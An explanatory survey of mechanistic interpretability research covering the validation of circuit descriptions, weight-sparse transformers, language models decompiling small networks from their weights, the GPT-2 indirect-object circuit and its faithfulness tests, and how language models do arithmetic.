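*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) sets out conditions that cover the internal steps as well. Its main example is a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which says that at least one of two things is true. The formula with clauses "x0 or x1" and "x1 or not x2" is satisfiable, because both clauses are true when x0 is true and the other two variables are false. The network read formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, and classified 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

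The first layer works as a parser. At the second variable of each clause, its attention head attends mainly to that variable and the one before it, so the vector at that position represents the whole clause. The second layer uses these vectors to determine whether the formula is satisfiable. Only 34 of its 512 MLP neurons have a noticeable effect on the answer, and all 34 push it towards "satisfiable". The formulas have five variables, so there are 32 possible assignments of true and false, and each neuron responds mostly to formulas that certain assignments satisfy. One strongly active neuron is enough to produce the answer "satisfiable", so the last step is a logical "or".

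The network tries every assignment. Much faster methods for 2-SAT exist, but brute force is feasible here because five variables have only 32 possible assignments. Fifty variables would have about 10¹⁵, so the algorithm described is practical only for small formulas.

To compare the network with this program, Palumbo and colleagues need a translation in each direction. One function, α, turns activations into the program's values, such as a list of clauses. Another, γ, turns the program's values back into activations. They then impose four axioms, each of which may fail on at most a share ε of inputs:

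- Prefix equivalence: after each step, the program run from the beginning has the same values as the translated state of the network.
- Component equivalence: each step of the program, starting from the network's own translated state, gives the network's next translated state.
- Prefix replaceability: the network still gives the same answer if the program takes over everything up to a given step.
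- Component replaceability: the network still gives the same answer if the program takes over one step.

In symbols, prefix equivalence requires Pr[α(N(x)) = P(x)] ≥ 1 − ε, where N is the first part of the network and P is the program up to the same point, each taking the input x in its own form. The prefix versions are included because small errors can add up. If ten steps each go wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole chain could go wrong on as many as half.

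Palumbo and colleagues tried two descriptions of the 34 neurons. The simpler one gives each neuron a list of assignments and predicts that the neuron is active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which account for assignments that make a neuron less active. The table shows the upper 95% confidence bound on ε for each step considered separately.

| Step | Internal state differs | Network's answer changes |
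|---|---|---|
| Parser | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Neurons, as decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Neurons, as lists of assignments | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Final "or" | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The parser always recovered the right clauses, ignoring the order of the two variables within a clause. But replacing the network's clause vectors with the parser's idealized ones changed some answers, so the network's vectors must contain something that the description leaves out. The figures for the neurons make the program look less accurate than it is, because a formula counts as a mismatch if the program is wrong about any one of the 34 neurons.

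The lists predict the network's answer better than the trees do, even though they are worse at predicting its neurons. A perfect 2-SAT solver would disagree with the network on about 0.24% of formulas, so a program that disagrees on 0.3% does about as well as any correct method would. Its answers are therefore poor evidence of how the network works, and the evidence has to come mostly from how well the program predicts the neurons. Even the trees get at least one neuron wrong in nearly a fifth of formulas.

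The result also depends on which internal states count as the same. Palumbo and colleagues checked the modular addition network too, and the published description matched it perfectly when they treated two states as equal if they had the same effect later on. When they compared values to one decimal place, the description never matched at the middle step.

### Training a network to be readable

Researchers can change how a model is trained instead of searching for a program in whatever training produces. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until about one in 1,000 was left in the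 sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could do it with everything else frozen at its average value. Each part is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single channel of the residual stream, and each connection is one nonzero weight. At the same level of task performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well.

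The circuit for closing a string has 12 parts and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Ten layers in, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the text, where its sign decides which mark the model predicts.

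This is a complete procedure, down to the individual weights. Its four central components (the two neurons and two channels of the attention head) have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Averaging is a crude way to count, so Gao and colleagues predicted two mistakes. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list would raise the average and make the model close the list with two brackets. A very long nested list would lower the average and make the model close it with only one. The model made both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also made the mistake on long lists, which suggests that they count in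 a similar way.

Few descriptions of circuits have passed a test like that. Still, the researchers chose these examples because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The short account of the bracket circuit also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons.

Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a leading model.

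Researchers have begun to use sparse models to study dense ones. They train a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to carry the change across, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other type. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect.

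A LessWrong post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits differ from the computations the models perform. The search is for any small set of parts that can do the task while the rest are frozen at their average values, so the full model might do the task another way. Gao and colleagues accept that this kind of freezing is an imperfect test. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger than for most, since predictions based on it held in the full model.

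Some evidence from single weights supports the approach. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

### Networks written by a language model

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at MIT, and three collaborators published the blog post "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming". They had given the weights of small networks, as plain text, to OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra. According to the summary in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), Astra named the game that each of four networks had learned to play, repaired a failing car controller by changing 3.5% of its weights, and wrote the weights of new game-playing networks without training them.

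*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) reports a three-day attempt at the Alan Turing Institute to reproduce this. The team asked Astra for a 20,486-weight network that plays a simple version of Breakout, in which a paddle keeps a ball in play. The original network scored 517, and theirs scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra did just as well on mirrored and upside-down versions that the team invented, so it can't simply have remembered a network from its training data.

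The team then gave one of these networks separately to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and asked each to translate it into Python. Both had the game's rules and source code and could analyse the weights with code, but they had instructions not to run the network or simulate the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the team tested. The network ignores the bricks. According to both programs, two neurons track which way the ball is moving, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

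This is close to a perfect result by the standards set out for circuits. The program is short, has named variables, runs in place of the network and matches the design that Astra described when it wrote the weights. The two models also decompiled three weaker networks, including one that scored 14 and one that scored 1, and the resulting programs reproduced the networks' bad moves as well as their good ones.

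However, the network was a program from the start. Astra made only 815 of the weights nonzero and used 6 of the 32 neurons in the first layer. Some weights were as large as 1,000, so the neurons that choose the move behave like switches that are fully on or off. In a network that learned by trial and error, nearly all the weights were nonzero and half of them were smaller than 0.08. Kundu repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5 on other control tasks and found that every controller the model wrote or repaired implemented a textbook method. The 49,189 matches show that a language model can turn weights back into code when the weights began as something like code, but they give little reason to expect that it could do the same with trained weights.

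This kind of writing works poorly for recognizing handwritten digits. Nobody has a short list of rules for telling a 4 from a 9, and Astra's digit networks got only 50% of the test images right on average. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82% right, and a trained network of the same size gets 97%.

### Reading weights that came from training

Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also each correctly named the game a trained network played in 12 out of 12 of the Turing team's tests, and both fell to chance when the team shuffled the weights. But the networks took separate input grids for the player, moving objects, targets and obstacles. Weights from squares that were never used stay small, so a simple heatmap of the first layer already shows a person where things appear on the board.

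To find out whether Astra could read more than that, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own. In their version of Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing to do nothing. Astra found all nine holes and named the game each time, but it said the player collects moles by stepping on them. In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra correctly described an object that moves down past hazards to a target on the bottom row, but it missed that the ship was firing the hazards and called the game Frogger in all three attempts. Astra had worked out what the inputs represent but little of what the network does with them.

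In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) argues that much of this reading is recognition of familiar patterns. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 each, without class names. Claude recognised that one had been trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known image dataset in which outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the rest are animals. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude still grouped those four together, which it could only have learned from the weights. But it used the class names from the usual order, and its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong.

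Other mistakes followed the same pattern. Claude mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of CIFAR-10 animals, and labelled its output for trees "frog". It often did simple calculations well, and correctly worked out, for example, that training had stopped after about three updates in some networks. By its own account, it read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle ones. Ahmed tested one model, mostly with single runs, and never asked it to calculate a network's output for a given image. Following 125,000 weights by hand may also be too much for any reader, so the experiment doesn't show that language models can't trace a computation.

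Kundu's results suggest that some questions about weights are much easier than others. Claude could examine the middle layers of small language models in a Python session. The models had been trained on Python code, romanised Japanese or English. In all 15 runs, Claude's answer included the head that copies earlier text. When asked what the model had been trained on, it answered "English" all 15 times. A copying head leaves a recognisable structure in the weight matrices, which Claude could look for by multiplying them. It had no similar method for identifying the training data, so it guessed the most likely answer.

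Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times (*AI models can tinker with one another's brains*) that Astra probably has these abilities only because it was trained on people's earlier experiments. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for reading, repairing and writing weights, concludes that the ability is real but at an early stage. Models still can't make precise repairs without damaging other things.

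The difficulty seems to be combining many small steps. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to predict the outputs of one-layer transformers from their weights (only about 2,000 per network). When the model had to compute a whole MLP block at once, its accuracy stayed at 45%, the same as if it had ignored the MLP's weights. When it did one matrix multiplication at a time and ordinary code did the rest, accuracy on new networks rose to 99%. Even then, the system predicts a network's output by redoing its arithmetic, which is far from finding a shorter program that does the same job.

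## Choosing the right name in a sentence: a circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 small is a general language model with 124 million parameters, which makes it a harder case for circuit research than a small network that does a single task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model continues the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence, so researchers call the task indirect object identification.

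GPT-2 scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

Three steps are enough to get the answer:

1. Find the name that occurs twice ("John").
2. Suppress it.
3. Copy the name that remains ("Mary").

Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small follows this procedure, using 26 of its 144 attention heads. Later researchers have studied their circuit more than any other in a language model, so there is more evidence than usual about how well the three steps describe it.

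### Which heads carry out which step

Researchers number heads by layer and then by position in the layer, starting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Step | Class of heads | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record where it is |
| Find | Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
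| Find | Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use that copy to locate the first |
| Suppress | S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Copy | Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| None | Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
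| None | Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

The model finds the repeated name by two routes. One uses the same pair of heads as the "Dursley" example, but the induction head's output serves as a pointer to the first "John" instead of raising the score of the token that came next.

Ten of the 26 heads are not part of the three steps. The two negative name movers work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong. The researchers found the backup heads when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks with spares. Four of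 the backups behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and one favours the wrong name.

The second step also works differently from its description. "Suppress John" suggests that the S-inhibition heads pass on the name, but they pass on two signals: which name occurred twice, and where it first occurred. To separate these, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were wrong. The results roughly fit a formula:

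logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here the position signal p is 1 if it is right and −1 if it points to the other name. The name signal t is 1 if it is right, 0 if it carries an unrelated name and −1 if it carries the other name. With the right name but the wrong position, the measured difference was −0.99, so the model gave "John" the higher score. With the right position and an unrelated name, the difference was still 2.45. The model therefore mainly suppresses a position in the sentence, whatever name is there. The position seems to be relative, because adding text before the sentence didn't change the result, but the researchers don't know exactly how the model encodes it.

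### Path patching

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. Ordinary activation patching shows that a head matters, but not whether it affects the output directly or by way of other heads. They therefore developed path patching, which tests one route at a time, from a sending head to a chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". Save the activations from both.
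2. Run the original sentence again with the sending head's output taken from the other version and every other head held at its original output. The change can now reach the receiver only directly or through MLPs. Save what the receiver gets.
3. Run the original sentence once more, give the receiver that saved input, and let everything after it respond normally. A large drop in the logit difference means that the route matters.

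When the receiver was the final output, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stood out as helping the model choose the right name, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 as hurting. The researchers then took as the receiver the part of the name movers' input that determines where they attend, and found the four S-inhibition heads. In two more rounds, they found the duplicate token and induction heads, and then the previous token heads.

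The researchers tested the function of each class of heads separately. For the name movers, they calculated what a head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the head's top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they patched the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The evidence for the duplicate token heads is weaker because the researchers ran out of time to check the weights.

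"Interpretability in the Wild" does not study the MLP layers in detail. Removing any single MLP after the first does little harm, but removing all of them makes the model prefer the wrong name. The circuit leaves every MLP in place, and its 26 attention heads can't do the task without them.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues kept the circuit's heads active only at the token positions where the circuit uses them, which is 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. They replaced every other head output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference.

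This averaging removes whatever varies between the sentences and keeps whatever they share, including the fact that a name should come next. The 87% therefore measures how well the circuit chooses between two names. The test doesn't cover how the model determines that the next word should be a name.

A faithful circuit can still miss parts of the mechanism. If a model contained two copies of the same circuit, either copy alone would be faithful. The completeness criterion is meant to detect such omissions. Let F be the average logit difference, M the model, C the circuit and K a set of heads in the circuit. If the circuit is complete, removing K should affect the circuit and the model equally, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K. This value was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search for the sets that made it largest found values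 of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing.

Minimality is a test of whether each head is needed. A head passes if removing it changes the result once some set of other heads has also been removed. All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was low, since some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

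A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness is not enough. It has 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers, which makes it closer to the three steps. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the model's, so it is at least as faithful as the full circuit. But it is much easier to show that it is incomplete. When the researchers removed whole classes of heads from both the model and the 13-head circuit, the model's performance held up far better.

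### Sentences in which both names repeat

The three steps give no answer if both names occur twice, so Wang and colleagues predicted that the model would do worse on such sentences. They tested this by inserting a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the part that introduces the two names and the part where John gives something away. The model then wrongly preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone didn't cause the errors. The prediction was correct, but the three steps don't explain why the model still chose correctly in more than three-quarters of the cases where both names were repeated.

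In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the model and the circuit on similar sentences, 200 of each kind.

| Sentences | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once, "John" twice | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Both names twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
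| "Mary" three times, "John" twice | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

A difference of 2.118 gives "Mary" about 89% of the two names' combined probability. In the last row, a procedure that suppressed the most repeated name would answer "John", but the model favoured "Mary", and the circuit favoured "Mary" more strongly than the model did.

The circuit succeeds when both names are repeated only because of how researchers run it on its own. The original circuit has a path to the duplicate token heads from the second "John" but none from the second "Mary", because ordinary sentences have no second "Mary". Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore removes the information that "Mary" is repeated, so the later heads receive only "John" as a repeated name and suppress it. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

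To explain the model itself, Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the new sentences. They found the same 26 heads, with 10 connections added to the original 110 for the second "Mary" and 10 more for the third. These circuits recovered 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference. The heads therefore work similarly on a wider range of sentences than the three steps cover.

A working algorithm would need a rule for choosing which repeated name to suppress, and the three steps don't include one. The model does better when "Mary" comes before "John", and head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name came first. Two of the S-inhibition heads also favour the second "John" even in the full model, for reasons the researchers did not establish.

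### How much the score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit's faithfulness in several reasonable ways. Some gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the scores rose substantially. When they also specified the token positions, which matches the original claim most closely, the median score was well above 100%. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with those from another sentence instead of an average, or when they ignored token positions.

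The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, while averaging the percentages for each prompt (75% and 200%) gives 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives a substantially higher score for their circuit. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, where the scores vary widely and a few reach tens of thousands of percent.

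Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their example is a tiny transformer, compiled by Tracr, that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Setting it to zero breaks the network, while replacing it with its value from another input changes nothing. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit only if working out the position counts as part of the task.

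The direction of the error can also vary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models. Keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, instead of only the selected ones, raised the circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without the details of the test.

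In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied statistical tests to six published circuits. Two came from Tracr models, so the right answer was known. The others were the name circuit, a circuit for choosing a later year, and two from small transformers: an induction circuit and one for completing Python documentation. They used three strict tests:

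- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outscore each other.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the performance of what is left should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: every connection should matter more than connections on random paths added to the circuit.

The Tracr circuits behaved as expected. The induction circuit passed the tests of independence and minimality, and the documentation circuit passed only minimality. The name circuit and the circuit for years failed all three tests. Removing about 20% of the name circuit's connections would reduce its faithfulness only slightly.

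However, the name circuit was more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model. It clearly includes something important to the task, even though the strict tests show that it isn't a clean, separate module.

### Consistency and specificity in newer models

Two papers from May 2026 examine whether "the circuit for a task" is a meaningful unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests six tasks, including this one, on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: two versions each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, and Qwen3. It defines a prompt's circuit as the top 10% of components, ranked by a fast approximation to activation patching, and the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least half of the prompts' circuits.

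Consistency is the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is the drop in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit, minus the average drop from removing the circuits of the other five tasks.

| Units | Consistency (median) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

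When circuits are built from large units, the same parts recur from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit does nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits are specific to their tasks but share few neurons between prompts. Preliminary results for circuits built from learned features in one Gemma model are similar to those for neurons. The name task is an exception, since removing its neuron circuit left its accuracy unchanged.

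The circuit found also depends on the search method. Two methods applied to the same task found circuits that shared 23% of their combined components, while one method applied to two different tasks found circuits that shared 56%.

These results don't transfer directly to the circuit in GPT-2. The automatic circuits consist largely of MLP layers (more than 90% in the Gemma models), which probably do general work that every task needs, while Wang and colleagues' circuit includes only attention heads. Those heads aren't used only for names, though. Most of the name movers, including the negative and backup ones, also affect predictions on repeated sequences of random tokens. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also cites a finding by Merullo and colleagues that a task about the colours of objects reuses 78% of the heads in GPT-2 medium's version of the circuit. Two tasks that share a head may use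 the same subroutine, or they may use the head for different purposes.

### Whether one task has one mechanism

The other paper, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, questions the assumption that a model handles every example of a task in the same way. Its first experiment deliberately mixes addition with a task in which the model is told the contents of several boxes and must say what is in one of them. Circuits were scored for faithfulness, on a scale where 1 matches the full model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, while the box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. It was about the same size as the others and combined connections from both. A high faithfulness score therefore can't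 show that the model uses only one mechanism.

The second experiment used variants of the same task. The name task had seven, with changes such as three people instead of two, passive sentences, or single letters instead of names. The researchers found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related ones, in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared 136 pairs of circuits across four tasks. Each circuit worked on the other's variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

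For the name task, the counts were 3, 14 and 4. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs transferred in both directions. The criterion is strict because any shortfall larger than measurement noise counts as a failure. One-way transfer is ambiguous because one mechanism may contain the other or the two may only overlap. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms.

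To address this, the paper groups prompts by which connections matter for them, then finds a circuit for each group. The grouping largely separated the two variants in all seven of those pairs. But the researchers had told the program how many groups to make, and the resulting circuits divided clearly between the variants in only four pairs. On the other three, the method was not consistently better than a random split.

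Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace which earlier outputs caused each head to attend where it did in a single sentence, without ablating anything outside the circuit. For the name task, the traces fell into distinct clusters, which depended heavily on the order of the names in GPT-2 small and on details of the wording in Pythia-160M. Heads in different clusters received different signals for identifying the right name. Miller and colleagues had already found that the circuit's faithfulness depends on the order of the names, although the three steps are the same whatever the order.

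But circuits with different parts don't always use different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for their copying task, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits had different connections, but each worked about as well on the tokens that weren't used to extract it, and a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. A circuit's failure on other inputs is therefore better evidence of separate mechanisms than low overlap between circuits.

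### Where the three steps stop predicting GPT-2

On the sentences that Wang and colleagues used, the three steps are a good summary of what most of the heads do. They work less well as a substitute for the model, because they always return the right name and so can't predict any mistakes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task is roughly 80%. This is well below Wang and colleagues' 99.3%, probably because they compared only the two names, while a model can also fail by predicting some other word. To predict those failures, an algorithm would have to include how the model determines that a name comes next.

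The formula for the position and name signals is closer to an algorithm than the three steps are. It predicts how far changing the S-inhibition heads' output shifts the model's preference, and when that preference flips to "John". But it covers only the second step, and Wang and colleagues derived it from the six measurements it summarises.

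## Arithmetic and route finding: procedures or collections of heuristics

There are several textbook procedures for adding numbers and for finding a route, but none for choosing the right name in a sentence. Researchers can therefore check whether a language model that learned from general text runs one of these procedures. The models they have studied don't seem to carry digits when they answer a sum in a single step. Researchers disagree about what the models do instead. One group describes a large collection of simple rules, and another describes a version of the clock procedure from the modular addition network.

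### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", had four tokens because each model treats a whole number up to some limit as a single token. The models therefore never receive the digits separately, which makes column-by-column addition harder.

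To find the circuit, the researchers took 100 prompts per operation that the model answered correctly. They replaced the activations of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with those from an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". In Llama3-8B, very few heads mattered. One copies the first number to the last position, another copies the operator, and another copies the second number. The MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer at that position, where a linear probe could read it from layer 16 of 32 onwards. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96.

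Within those later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer were enough, or 3,200 for each operation. The researchers plotted how active each neuron was for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300, and many of the plots showed clear stripes or patches. They sorted the neurons into types:

- Range: active when one of the numbers, or the result, lies in some interval, such as a result between 150 and 180.
- Remainder: active when a number or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 on division by 5.
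- Digit pattern: active when certain digits appear in certain places, such as a 6 in the tens place.
- Identical numbers: active when both numbers are the same. In subtraction, such neurons raise the score of 0.
- Several results: raises the scores of two to four unrelated answers (division only).

A neuron counted as matching a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the prompts that activated it most. By this standard, 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule.

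Many of these neurons slightly raise the scores of answers that fit their rule. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron raises the scores of results between 150 and 180, another those of results that end in 8, and a third those of results that leave a remainder of 2 on division by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158 fits the third. No single rule is enough to determine the answer, and the model can apply the rules in any order. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

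They tested it with two kinds of ablation. In the first, they silenced all the neurons of one heuristic and compared 100 prompts that the rule covers with 100 that it doesn't. Accuracy fell more on the covered prompts, by an average of 29 points from about 95%. It didn't fall further because other heuristics still supported the right answer and some neurons fail to respond to prompts that their rule covers. In the second test, they identified the heuristics that should apply to the numbers in each prompt, then silenced the neurons that best fitted those heuristics. This reduced accuracy far more than silencing the same number of neurons from heuristics that shouldn't apply. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

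So the labels predict which neurons a given sum depends on. But the researchers only silenced neurons and did not replace them with the idealised rules, which would have shown whether the rules are enough to get the right answers. The account is also poor at predicting mistakes. Prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons, on average, than prompts it got right, and the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was only slightly weaker.

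### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a more orderly description of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They began with how the models represent numbers. In GPT-J, the vector for a number a between 0 and 99 is roughly

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a fitted matrix and the list includes a cosine and a sine for each T. Each T is a dial with that many marks. The dial with ten marks gives the last digit, for example, and the one with two marks shows whether the number is even. Because the vector also contains a itself, the numbers rise as they go round, so the shape is a helix.

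To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, the researchers patched the fitted helix into a run on a different sum. This raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial fit.

They then proposed that GPT-J adds with the clock procedure. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs read the answer from it. This description can partly replace the network's own computation. When the researchers replaced the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons with fitted wave formulas, the model kept about 75% of the performance that the real inputs gave.

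However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the central step, the trigonometry that would produce the helix for a + b. They can show only that the helix appears. The evidence is also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, which gets 98.0% of these sums right, than for GPT-J, which gets 80.5%. They think Llama probably uses other methods as well. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds wave-like representations of numbers across language models, but models with similar representations can differ fundamentally in functional structure, which is another reason not to infer the procedure from the shape.

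When GPT-J answers an addition problem with a wrong number, the number is exactly 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 27.9%. The answers that are 10 too low don't seem to come from forgotten carries. Those would be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference.

Another possible cause of the errors is that the dials barely distinguish the right answer from one that is off by 10. Both sit at the same mark on the dials with 2, 5 and 10 marks, and they are only 36 degrees apart on the dial with 100. If all four dials had equal weight, the right answer would score 4, an answer off by 10 about 3.8, and an answer off by 1 only about 1.1. This fits the paper's conclusion that the errors arise when the later layers read out the answer. However, a bag of heuristics with accurate rules for the last digit and vague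 rules for the range would make the same mistakes, so the errors don't show which account is right.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how learned features influence each other and the output. Two paths run side by side:

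1. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
2. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. The estimate is 3 too low, but any estimate from 91 to 99 would give 95. No step has to carry a 1, because the estimate already covers the tens.

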